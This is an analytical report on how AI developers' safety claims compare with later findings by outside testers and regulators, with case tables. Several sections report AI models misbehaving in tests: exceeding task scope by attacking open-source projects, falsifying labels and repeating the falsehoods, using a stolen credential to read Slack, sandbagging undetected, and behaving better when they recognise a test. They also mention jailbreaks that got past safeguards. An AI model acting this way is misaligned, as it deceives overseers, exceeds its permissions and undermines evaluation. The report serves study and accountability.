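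The OpenAI card reports that, in a subset of runs chosen as especially likely to go wrong, Astra always considered the limits of the task in its written reasoning. It also reports that Astra often tried to ask for permission (81%) but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of these cases, Astra had recognised in its reasoning that the messages were automated.

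| | OpenAI's honeypot test | UK AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned task | The hardest ExploitGym problems | Simulated challenges that earlier attempts had failed |
| Off-limits shortcut | Planted services next to the target | Open-source projects on the internet |
| Environment | Vulnerable services the model could attack | Responses written by other AI models |
| Astra's failure rate | 0% | 12%, or 0.4% with a more explicit ban |

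The two results measure different behaviour, so they don't conflict. A model could learn to leave nearby infrastructure alone and still treat a stranger's software project as a route to its goal. OpenAI wrote that its training had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions on other tasks, and that the honeypot tested whether the effect carried over to an unfamiliar opportunity. It did in the honeypot, but UK AISI's test suggests that it did not fully extend to the internet.

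The 0% is therefore accurate for the test OpenAI ran. The problem is that OpenAI's launch page described the test as a measure of whether a model with a difficult task will exceed its scope. UK AISI tested the same general question and got 12%. A customer who took the 0% to mean that Astra stays within its limits on hard tasks would have been wrong in UK AISI's test. Gooding pointed out in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI had left the independent findings out of its launch announcement, although it had published them in the card.

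On 28 September, 25 days after the launch, UK AISI reported that Astra carried out such attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. For this behaviour, the finding contradicts OpenAI's claim that Astra was "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol". But Astra did better in nearly all of OpenAI's own comparisons, so whether it is better aligned overall depends on how much weight a reader gives to an uncommon but serious failure.

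OpenAI revised the card on 9 September and wrote in the changelog that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It also warned that the honeypot test involved only two planted services, so it provided limited evidence about other tasks. The card's opening summary now directs readers to the limitations that evaluation awareness introduces. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day with nearly the same text, makes the comparison with Sol without that warning.

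### How evaluation awareness weakens a low failure rate

Suppose a model misbehaves in 4% of the situations it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of an evaluator's scenarios as tests, the evaluator will measure a failure rate of 2%. If it recognises 95%, the measured rate will be 0.2%, although its behaviour in real use hasn't changed.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated task of labelling data for research on the welfare of AI systems. According to OpenAI, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. When questioned after falsifying labels, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims or withheld a correction. It falsified nothing in another 20,000 runs in which the instructions explained how inaccurate data would harm welfare.

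The difference is too large to be due to chance. But across all of Apollo's tests, Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the high setting. Apollo could not read Sol's reasoning. Because of this awareness, and because it had only three days for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against Astra being aligned.

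The recognition of tests that Astra wrote down is not enough to explain its low failure rate. Even if it had recognised half the labelling runs as tests and behaved perfectly in all of them, its failure rate in the other half would have been only 0.34%. Recognition that never appears in the written reasoning is a bigger problem, because nobody can count it. OpenAI found that Astra could do more without written reasoning than earlier models, had more control over what it wrote, and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told Astra to underperform secretly, it could do so undetected.

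OpenAI tried to reduce the problem by replaying 54,218 real coding tasks from inside the company and having each model produce the next step. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. In one case, Astra took a credential from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is better evidence of improvement than the honeypot result because the tasks came from ordinary work, but OpenAI could only exclude tasks where the models wrote down their awareness.

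Evaluation awareness can also make a high failure rate less alarming. In UK AISI's test, Astra's reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If Astra attacked only targets it had correctly identified as fake, the 12% would be much weaker evidence of what it would do on the real internet. But the institute noted that models from other developers had wrongly described real environments as simulated before taking harmful action, as Mythos 5 did in the PyPI attack. A model's statement that its environment is simulated is therefore a poor reason to dismiss what it does next. UK AISI was running further experiments on this when OpenAI published the card.

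### METR's review of Anthropic's research claims

Anthropic also reports on how much its models are speeding up its research. If AI helps build better AI, models could improve faster than people can check whether they are safe. In the June system card, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 remained well below the level of its human engineers and that its abilities were improving at the expected rate. It added that testing by METR, an independent evaluator, was consistent with this conclusion.

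In November 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and found that it understated how much the company's research had accelerated. This doesn't show that METR's June testing was wrong, because that testing concerned what one model could do, whereas in the autumn METR had access to internal data about the company's progress. In a separate assessment dated 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research.

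Outsiders can't fully check that estimate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, but it attributed this to its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, not to what it had observed from current ones.

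## When regulators treat a safety claim as false, 2024 to 2026

Unlike outside testers, regulators can make a developer withdraw a claim. In the United States they have mostly relied on ordinary advertising law, under which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general pursue companies that mislead customers. Newer laws in California, New York and the European Union deal directly with what developers publish about severe risks.

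### Vague praise and factual claims

Lawyers call vague praise "puffery". Courts seldom treat it as a factual promise, because they assume that buyers don't rely on it. In 2000, for example, a US appeals court ruled that the Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was only an opinion when it stood alone. The court also ruled that the slogan became a misleading factual claim once the company ran it alongside advertisements comparing its sauce and dough with Pizza Hut's. (Pizza Hut still lost, because it hadn't shown that the claim affected what people bought.)

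The FTC set out a rule in 1984 that a company must have evidence for a specific claim when it makes the claim. It also expects companies to have evidence for what an advertisement implies. If reasonable customers could understand a statement in two ways, and one of them is false, the company is liable for the false one.

A safety claim made at launch can be unlawful if the developer never ran tests to support it, even if nobody ever publishes a result that contradicts it. A jailbreak published a week after release doesn't by itself make the claim unlawful, because the developer may have had good tests behind it at the time.

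### IntelliVision and "zero bias"

IntelliVision, a company in San Jose, sells face-recognition software for products such as home security systems. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, the company advertised "zero gender or racial bias" on its website at various times between late 2018 and early 2024. It also claimed that its technology "ensures the system cannot be fooled by a photo or video image".

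Much of the evidence against these claims came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that tests face-recognition software.

| IntelliVision's claim | What the FTC alleged |
|---|---|
| Zero gender or racial bias | Error rates in NIST's tests differed by sex and region of birth |
| One of the highest accuracy rates on the market | Not in NIST's top 100 in December 2023, measured by how often software fails to match two pictures of the same person |
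| Trained on millions of faces | Trained on about 100,000 people, plus altered copies of their pictures |
| Cannot be fooled by a photo or video | The company's testing was too weak to support an unqualified claim |

IntelliVision submitted its software to NIST in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and NIST published the results on its website. The FTC announced its case in December 2024, about six years after the company began making the claims. In the last row of the table, the FTC's allegation was that the company had promised more than it had tested, and the FTC did not allege that anyone had fooled the system.

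IntelliVision settled with the FTC, whose *IntelliVision Technologies Corp.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024) describes an order lasting 20 years, with some exceptions. The company may not misrepresent its software's accuracy, its performance across different groups or its ability to detect spoofing. It may not make any claim about accuracy, bias or spoofing unless it has "competent and reliable testing" to support the claim when it makes it. It must also keep records of its tests, including anything that "calls into question or contradicts the results". The order's listed terms include no payment, but the FTC warned that each later violation could cost the company up to $51,744.

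The FTC's commissioners voted 5–0 to approve the final order against IntelliVision, and Bloomberg Law's *FTC Settles IntelliVision Deceptive Facial Recognition Claims* (2025) dates the announcement to 14 January 2025. In July 2025 the White House told the FTC to review all its orders and try to change or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation. That December the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool. According to Wiggin and Dana's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order*, the agency said it would still pursue companies that "deceive consumers about the capabilities of their generative AI". In January 2026 the FTC's case page, *In the Matter of Intellivision Technologies Corp*, listed no change to the IntelliVision order.

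Andrew Ferguson, then one of the five commissioners, wrote separately about the word "bias". He argued that unequal error rates are one definition, but that others might consider what the developers intended, how carefully they tried to avoid disparities, or whether a disparity reflects something real in the data. Ferguson declined to choose between them. IntelliVision had used the word without defining it, so it needed evidence for every meaning a reasonable customer might have given it. One such meaning was unequal error rates, which the company's software had.

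### "Safest yet" and "blocks 99% of attempts"

Ferguson's argument matters more now that he chairs the FTC. Applying it to safety claims would be awkward for AI developers, because "safe" is at least as ambiguous as "biased".

"Safest yet" could be treated as either puffery or a factual claim. The FTC treated "one of the highest accuracy rates on the market" as factual, but accuracy can be measured and NIST publishes rankings. Safety has no agreed measure, so a court could well dismiss "safest yet" as puffery if it stood alone on a launch page. It would be harder to dismiss next to a chart of test scores, where readers would take it as a summary of the chart. The developer might then need evidence both that the new model refuses more harmful requests and that it is harder to jailbreak, since customers could reasonably understand "safest" either way. OpenAI had evidence that GPT-5 refused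 more harmful requests, but not that it was harder to jailbreak.

"Blocks 99% of attempts" is plainly a factual claim. A company making it would need enough test results to support the figure before publishing it. One failure in 100 attempts gives a rate of 99%, but a 95% confidence interval extends down to about 94.5%. The company would also need to specify which attempts the figure covers, as Anthropic did with its 99% figure for Fable 5. Otherwise, the advertisement could lead customers to think it covers attacks in general.

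### Pieces Technologies and a rate of 1 in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises patients' records and drafts clinical notes. At least four Texas hospitals used it. Like other language-model products, the software can hallucinate, or state things that aren't true. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, which is the same number.

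Pieces would have had to check about 300,000 independent outputs and find no severe errors to show with 95% confidence that the true rate was below 1 in 100,000. A single severe error would have meant checking many more. The rate also means little unless readers know whether it is per summary, per sentence or per individual fact, and what makes an error "severe".

Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces on 18 September 2024, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024). Paxton's office concluded that the company's error-rate figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. This was more cautious than the FTC's conclusion about IntelliVision's accuracy, where the FTC could cite public test results. Pieces denied wrongdoing and, as Healthcare Dive reported, maintained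 that its error rate was accurate.

Pieces paid nothing but signed an "assurance of voluntary compliance" with Texas. The law firm Holland & Knight (2024) described the main remedy as "clear and conspicuous disclosures" of such metrics. Texas used its existing law on deceptive trade practices, so other states with similar laws could bring similar cases without new AI legislation.

Both companies settled, so no court decided whether their claims were false. The cases are better evidence of which claims regulators will challenge than of which claims they could prove false at trial.

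### California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk

While advertising law protects customers, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers what developers publish about dangers to everyone else. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, regardless of how capable the model is.

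A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, and a system card can serve as the report. If the developer and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, the developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A developer may withhold material for reasons such as protecting trade secrets or public safety. It must then describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

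The law forbids frontier developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Neither ban covers a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances.

SB 53 punishes dishonest or careless safety claims, but it does not punish a claim just because it later turns out to be wrong. Suppose two developers both write that testers spent 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak for biological weapons and found none. The first has records of an honest search, while the second knows that its testers found a jailbreak in the last week. If an outsider breaks both models the next day, SB 53's exception should protect only the first developer.

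The definition of catastrophic risk covers only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a model escaping its developer's or user's control, or a model committing a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human supervision. A false claim that a model won't explain how to make petrol bombs would fall outside this definition. Many false claims about stopping human hackers probably would too, because the cyberattack provision covers only models acting largely on their own.

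The definition also excludes information that the public can already get in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer could therefore point to a textbook, but could not rely on Anthropic's argument about Fable 5 that rival models would have given the same output.

California's attorney general enforces SB 53. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers added the good-faith exception late and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The penalty applies to large developers, according to a California Legislature summary, so a smaller frontier developer could break the ban on misleading statements without facing the penalty.

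### New York and the European Union

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, with agreed amendments that brought it close to California's law. The act requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. The attorney general can sue over missing reports or false statements, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law was due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so New York could not use it against claims made in 2026.

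Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that poses what EU law calls systemic risk. They must explain why they consider the risks acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. System cards often omit these conditions. A developer that wrote "our safeguards are adequate unless attackers can run thousands of automated attempts from new accounts" would give testers a clear way to disprove the claim.

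The public may not see the full report, however, because it goes to the AI Office and signatories publish a summary only where it is needed to assess or reduce the risks. The code is also voluntary. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine developers for giving it incorrect or misleading information, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its power to impose these fines began in August 2026.

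### The 2026 subpoenas and lawsuits

On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported that the agency wanted documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, as well as marketing materials. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News, which reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the inquiry began that summer.

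The incidents that prompted the subpoenas mostly involved models hacking websites or behaving deceptively during tests, not the wording of system cards. But with both the marketing materials and the internal records, the FTC could compare what each company told customers with what it knew at the time. Advertising law requires this comparison, and outside testers can't make it. The Commerce Department didn't need to make it when it used export controls against Fable 5 in June.

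The FTC uses such subpoenas to gather evidence before it decides whether to sue. It issues a complaint only when it has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, and even a complaint is only an allegation. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that on 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. People at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic told investors that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design. It had also warned that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny.

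Several states have gone further and sued OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, accuses the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of deceptively marketing ChatGPT as safe and reliable. Some of the statements Florida objects to, such as that safety is "core to our mission", are so general that OpenAI could plausibly defend them as puffery. Florida also objects to assurances to parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers, which are more likely to count as factual claims. Some of its evidence is only loosely related to its allegations. For example, it cites a study in which about 45% of chatbots' answers on world events contained errors, but the study covered several companies' products, so the figure isn't ChatGPT's error rate.

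At least eight more states had sued by mid-October, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). They allege that OpenAI misled people into thinking that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. The allegation will be hard to test unless the states can tie "adequate" to something specific that OpenAI promised.

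### Whether liability improves safety claims

The argument for liability is that a company will check a claim more carefully if it may have to defend it. Samuel Levine, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau during the IntelliVision case, said companies shouldn't advertise bias-free AI "unless they can back those claims up". IntelliVision must now test before making a claim and keep any results that contradict it. If AI developers did the same, they could hardly call a model the most aligned in the world on a launch page based on one comparison with a few rivals.

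*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the opposing argument that the law's ban on misleading statements gives companies "an incentive" to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. One participant suggested that companies would probably be safer saying nothing, in interviews or online. If companies did that, the public would lose information such as OpenAI's voluntary disclosure that UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing GPT-5.6. A more cautious legal department might have cut that disclosure.

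SB 53 limits this effect by requiring some disclosure and protecting honest mistakes. A large developer can't leave catastrophic risk out of its report, but it can still write a vague summary, and advertising law gives it a reason to. Claiming "We blocked 98% of attacks" exposes a company to a demand for its test records, while "our most robust safeguards yet" may pass as puffery. Many cards for open-weight models are already this vague about safety.

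Liability is therefore more likely to improve claims where the law also requires developers to publish particular numbers and test conditions, which SB 53 does not. Its $1 million penalty is also small for a large developer. Florida's complaint values OpenAI at more than $850 billion, so the penalty would be about 0.0001% of the company's value. A fine of that size probably won't stop a large developer from making safety claims, but it won't do much to deter misleading ones either. The publicity of a state lawsuit, or an order that requires 20 years of documented testing, may matter more.

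## How the contradicted claims were worded and how long they lasted

Fifteen of the cases have both a dated claim and a dated result from an outside tester or regulator. In the table's last column, "as worded" means the result contradicted the claim's literal wording. "Natural reading" means the result contradicted only what many readers would have taken the claim to mean.

| Source and date | Claim | Format | Outside result | Lag | Effort | What the result contradicted |
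|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation paper, November 2015 | "more suitable for deployment in security sensitive settings" | Comparative | Attack succeeded on 96.4% of images, July 2016 | About 8 months | Not reported | As worded |
| Seven image-defence papers, October 2017 | Stated accuracy under attack, such as 32.8% | Rate | Lower accuracy in retests (0% in that case), 1 February 2018 | 97 days | Not reported | As worded |
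| IntelliVision website, from late 2018 | "zero gender or racial bias" | Absolute | FTC complaint citing NIST tests, December 2024 | About 6 years | Three submissions to NIST | As worded, the FTC alleged |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 page, 14 March 2023 | "safer and more useful responses" | Comparative | GPT-4 more toxic than GPT-3.5 under adversarial instructions, June 2023 | About 3 months | 2,400 toxicity prompts | Natural reading |
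| Anthropic's classifier post, 3 February 2025 | No universal jailbreak in "over 3,000" hours | Search | One confirmed in a public demonstration, 13 February | 10 days | About 3,700 hours, 339 people | Natural reading |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 launch post, 7 August 2025 | "advances the frontier on safety" | Comparative | Several jailbreaks, 8 August | 1 day | Three messages in one case | Natural reading |
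| Google's Gemini 3 launch, 18 November 2025 | "most secure model yet" | Comparative | AIM Intelligence bypass, February 2026 | Under 3 months | Under 5 minutes | Natural reading, on thin evidence |
| Anthropic's Opus 4.6 launch page, February 2026 | Safety "as good as, or better than" other frontier models' | Comparative | AIM Intelligence bypass, February 2026 | About 5 days | 30 minutes | Natural reading |
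| xAI's Grok 4.20 card, 7 April 2026 | Refuses "almost all harmful requests", "even under adversarial attack" | Rate, without a figure | FAR.AI broke Grok 4.5, 29 July | 113 days | About $58 per universal jailbreak | Nothing: different version |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 release, 23 April 2026 | "our strongest set of safeguards to date" | Comparative | UK AISI's universal jailbreak, in the system card | 0 days | 6 expert hours | Natural reading |
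| Anthropic's Fable 5 launch post, 9 June 2026 | "safe for general use" | Absolute | Amazon's bypass, public by 12 June | 3 days | Several manual steps | Natural reading |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 card, 9 June 2026 | "more aligned behavior than models from other developers" | Comparative | UK AISI's incident report, 4 August | 56 days | 43 runs | Natural reading |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card, 9 July 2026 | "our most robust yet" | Comparative | UK AISI's universal jailbreaks, in the same card | 0 days | Often within hours | Natural reading |
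| OpenAI's Astra launch page, 3 September 2026 | Exceeded its scope in 0% of cases | Rate | UK AISI's 12%, in the system card | 0 days | 499 runs | Natural reading |
| OpenAI's Astra card, 3 September 2026 | "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol" | Comparative | UK AISI's own report, 28 September | 25 days | Not reported | Natural reading, for one behaviour |

Only three results contradicted a claim as worded, and none of those claims came from a language-model developer. The image-defence researchers had published accuracy figures and described the attacker they were defending against, so others could repeat the test. IntelliVision had claimed that its facial recognition software had zero gender or racial bias. Most of the language-model developers made claims too vague for a single result to disprove.

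### What the claims left out

The claims "safe for general use" and "zero gender or racial bias" have no stated limits, so a reader can't tell which harms, users or test conditions they cover.

Comparisons are often less precise than they look. Eight of the claims compare a company's model with others, but the company named the other model only in the claims about GPT-4 and Astra. Three use "yet" or "to date", which limits the comparison to the company's own earlier models. Anthropic's two claims make the comparison with rivals as a group, and "advances the frontier" doesn't specify a comparison.

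In *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues (2026) extracted 74 claims from the GPT-5 system card and inferred 22 requirements that the claims seemed meant to satisfy. Nine of the requirements are wholly or partly comparisons with earlier models, on subjects such as jailbreaks, deception and invented facts. The requirements are in the researchers' words, not OpenAI's, and they come from a single card.

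Calling a model a company's "safest yet" can mean little, because it compares the model only with the company's own earlier ones. In November 2025, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute collected results for *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025), which combines five public tests. On one of them, HarmBench, GPT-5 scored 0.98 out of 1 and Grok 4 scored 0.40. If xAI had then released a model that scored 0.50, the company could truthfully have called it its safest yet on that test, even though the score was about half of GPT-5's.

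Claims that use words such as "robust" need to specify the attacker, because a model that withstands a novice may not withstand a specialist. xAI did mention an attack in its Grok 4.20 card, but it had tested the underlying model with an in-house set of single-message jailbreak templates, which can't adapt to the model's answers. The figures in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) suggest that such templates can be very weak. Grok 4.1 answered 7% of the forbidden requests in its reasoning mode and 5% in its faster mode without a jailbreak, but 2% or fewer in both modes with the jailbreaks. Because the jailbreaks made the model refuse more often, testing with them doesn't show much about what a competent attacker could do.

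A developer can also present the result of one test as a trait of the model, as OpenAI did with Astra's 0%, which came from a test with two planted services. Khuu and colleagues found that OpenAI's case for GPT-5's fairness rested on one bias benchmark, and that the card never defined fairness. Averages can cause the same problem. Grok 4 had a respectable-sounding overall score of 0.84 on the Stanford benchmark because high marks on the other four tests made up for its 0.40 on one test.

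Developers sometimes disclosed a limitation in a model's card but left it out of the launch announcement. OpenAI's GPT-5 launch post didn't mention the lack of clear progress against jailbreaks, and its Astra launch page left out UK AISI's 12% figure. The safety passage on Anthropic's Opus 4.6 launch page didn't mention the model's risky unrequested actions.

In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the launch post for both models, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour was low and similar to that of Opus 4.8, and referred readers to the card for details. It included the less favourable comparison with Mythos Preview and the warning about reckless actions only in the card.

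"Safe for general use" is in the first sentence of the same Anthropic post, but the caveat that universal jailbreaks are probably impossible to prevent comes much later, after more than a dozen customer endorsements. A customer who stopped at the first paragraph would have missed the caveat.

### How a test result becomes an assurance

Samadi's 2026 comparison of eight release documents helps to explain how these gaps arise. The documents cover OpenAI's GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro (two documents) and Meta's Muse Spark. Samadi argues that developers turn evidence into a safety claim in four steps:

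- They compress test results into a score, chart or risk label.
- They tie the label to a company policy, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.
- They choose tables, outside assessments and short caveats to support it.
- They present the release as acceptable within a defined setting, usually after adding safeguards.

Information can be lost at each step. OpenAI rated GPT-4o's overall risk "medium" because its highest rating in any category was medium, for persuasion. Samadi warns that readers may remember such a label and forget the threshold, the tasks and the version behind it. In a separate article about the same rating, *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, Samadi accepts that developers have to compress their results. Readers should still be able to trace the label back to the result.

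Samadi found better practice in other documents. OpenAI warned in the o1 card that its tests gave a lower bound on risk, because better prompting or further training might reveal more ability. It also noted that it had tested a near-final model, so the released one might perform differently. Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached a dangerous level of ability in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so it applied stricter protections. Meta reported Muse Spark's risk before and after adding safeguards, which lets readers distinguish the model's abilities from what the product allows.

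These examples attach the uncertainty to a particular result or decision. Samadi contrasts this with a general disclaimer, which protects the company but leaves the reader unsure which results to doubt. A reader of the o1 card knows that the risk figures might be too low, whereas "mitigations have limitations" could apply to anything.

Google DeepMind presented its case for Gemini 3 Pro in a short model card, a longer risk report and a note on methods. Samadi thought the three documents were strong together but expected many readers to see only the card. Customers who saw only the phrase "most secure model yet" had even less information.

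Samadi's study is one person's close reading. It doesn't count how often each fault occurs or check the claims against later outside tests. GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro appear in both Samadi's sample and the table above, but the contradicted claims came from their launch publicity, so the overlap can't show whether claims in better documents last longer.

In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule used a three-point scale to grade the support for 412 claims from 68 Hugging Face model cards and 24 benchmark reports. Overall, 38.1% of the claims were well supported and 20.1% had no adequate support. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% lacking adequate support. An unsupported claim may still be true, so these figures don't show how many safety claims were false.

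*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports a similar gap in 100 Hugging Face model cards. More than 90% covered technical subjects such as the model's design and computing needs. Many mentioned safety testing, but few described it in depth.

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, argue that the claims with the highest stakes are the hardest to reproduce. Developers often release enough for others to rerun an ordinary ability test, but for a claim such as "red teamers found no meaningful help with weapons", they almost never publish the procedure or explain how much help would have counted as meaningful. The paper supports this argument with examples rather than a count. Some of the secrecy is justified, since a full set of weapons questions could help an attacker.

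In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) studied the language of 75 safety documents from three companies. They found that the companies presented risk as urgent and wide-ranging, and safety as a process of constant monitoring, red teaming and gradual release. They also found that the companies divided responsibility among themselves, users and governments without making clear who was accountable. Describing safety as a continuing process is often honest, but it makes failure hard to define. For example, OpenAI answered the GPT-5 jailbreak reports by saying that it was "continually improving safeguards", a claim that no jailbreak could contradict.

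### Calendar time and working time

The next table leaves out Grok 4.20 because FAR.AI tested a different version. It counts the seven image-defence papers as one case because one team refuted them all on the same day.

| Format | Cases | Median lag | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative | 9 | 25 days | 0 days to about 8 months |
| Absolute | 2 | Too few | 3 days to about 6 years |
| Rate | 2 | Too few | 0 to 97 days |
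| Search | 1 | Too few | 10 days |
| Threshold, cost, mathematically certified | 0 | None | None |

Only comparative claims have enough cases for a median, and that median is not robust. It falls from 25 days to 5 if we count only the seven claims made since August 2025. The 5-day figure is the lag for Opus 4.6, whose date comes from an anonymous website. A different date for that case could put the median anywhere from 1 to 25 days.

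The two absolute claims have almost nothing in common. The six years for IntelliVision are counted up to the FTC's complaint, but NIST may have published contradicting figures well before then. These durations therefore can't show whether absolute claims are contradicted sooner than comparative ones.

The closest case to a contradicted threshold claim involves Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. About three months later, in November, METR found that the report understated how much Anthropic's research had accelerated. METR was criticising the report's overall account rather than a particular sentence about a threshold.

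Threshold claims may be missing partly because the thresholds are vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and their policies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. Several measured risk relative to competitors, so a company's standard could weaken whenever its rivals' did.

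Across all formats, half of the 14 contradictions came within ten days. Three had a lag of zero because OpenAI published the contrary finding itself, in the system card. A lag of zero can therefore be a sign of openness. If OpenAI had left UK AISI's findings out of the GPT-5.6 card, the lag would have been longer and customers would have been worse off.

The lag also depends on how long testers take to publish and which document it is counted from. Timm and colleagues published their leaderboard about two weeks after running the tests. The lag is 113 days if counted from the Grok 4.20 card, but 15 days if counted from xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), which is dated 14 July and covers the version FAR.AI tested.

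Expert effort is a better measure than calendar lag of how well a safeguard works, and by that measure some systems have improved a great deal. In the clearest example, UK AISI broke one leading system in 10 minutes and another in seven hours. Calendar lag doesn't reflect that improvement, since both attacks fit into a working day.

Testers in the cases above measured effort in expert hours, combined hours of a crowd, messages, runs or dollars, and there is no sound way to convert between these units. AIM Intelligence's 30 minutes and UK AISI's six hours also concern different harms, safeguards and standards of success. The rise from minutes to hours is therefore good evidence about the two systems UK AISI compared, but not about a trend across the industry. The added hours delayed UK AISI's experts, but they still broke both systems.

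### Why the table doesn't give a failure rate

The table can't show whether safety claims usually fail, or how quickly, because it includes only cases with an apparent contradiction. It also includes only a sentence or two about each model, while Khuu and colleagues found 74 claims in the GPT-5 card alone.

Safety claims that hold up rarely make the news. In the Fable 5 launch post, Anthropic described the model as having "greater resistance to jailbreaks than our previous generally accessible models". A week later, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* partly supported this claim, finding that the most successful kind of attack worked about half as often on Fable 5 as on Opus 4.8. That result came almost as quickly as Amazon's, but a list of contradicted claims leaves it out.

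Leaving out claims that haven't been contradicted also understates how long claims typically last. Suppose developers make ten claims on the same day. Testers contradict three of them, after 1, 5 and 25 days, and the other seven remain uncontradicted after 90 days. The median time to contradiction for those three is 5 days, but most of the ten claims have lasted at least 90 days.

Recent claims have also had less time to be contradicted. OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September 2026, so when the count stopped on 5 December, the longest possible lag for a claim made at the launch was 93 days. The four claims in the table from before 2025 lasted between about three months and six years, while the ten contradicted claims made since then had a median lag of four days. Testing has probably become faster, but some of the drop is due to the cutoff date.

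Companies that publish little do not appear in the table. In mid-2025 the Future of Life Institute compared what seven developers had reported about their main models. Anthropic's card for Claude 4 was 122 pages long. DeepSeek's technical report on R1 had no safety evaluations, and the institute found no relevant card for xAI's Grok 3. Anthropic and OpenAI account for ten of the table's fifteen claims, which may reflect how much they publish and how closely people watch them more than how careful they are.

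Testers also tend to start with well-known models. When the Future of Life Institute collected the Stanford scores in November 2025, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max had none. But among the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models, Chae and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's downloads and how much its card covered safety and related subjects, which depended more on the developer's habits.

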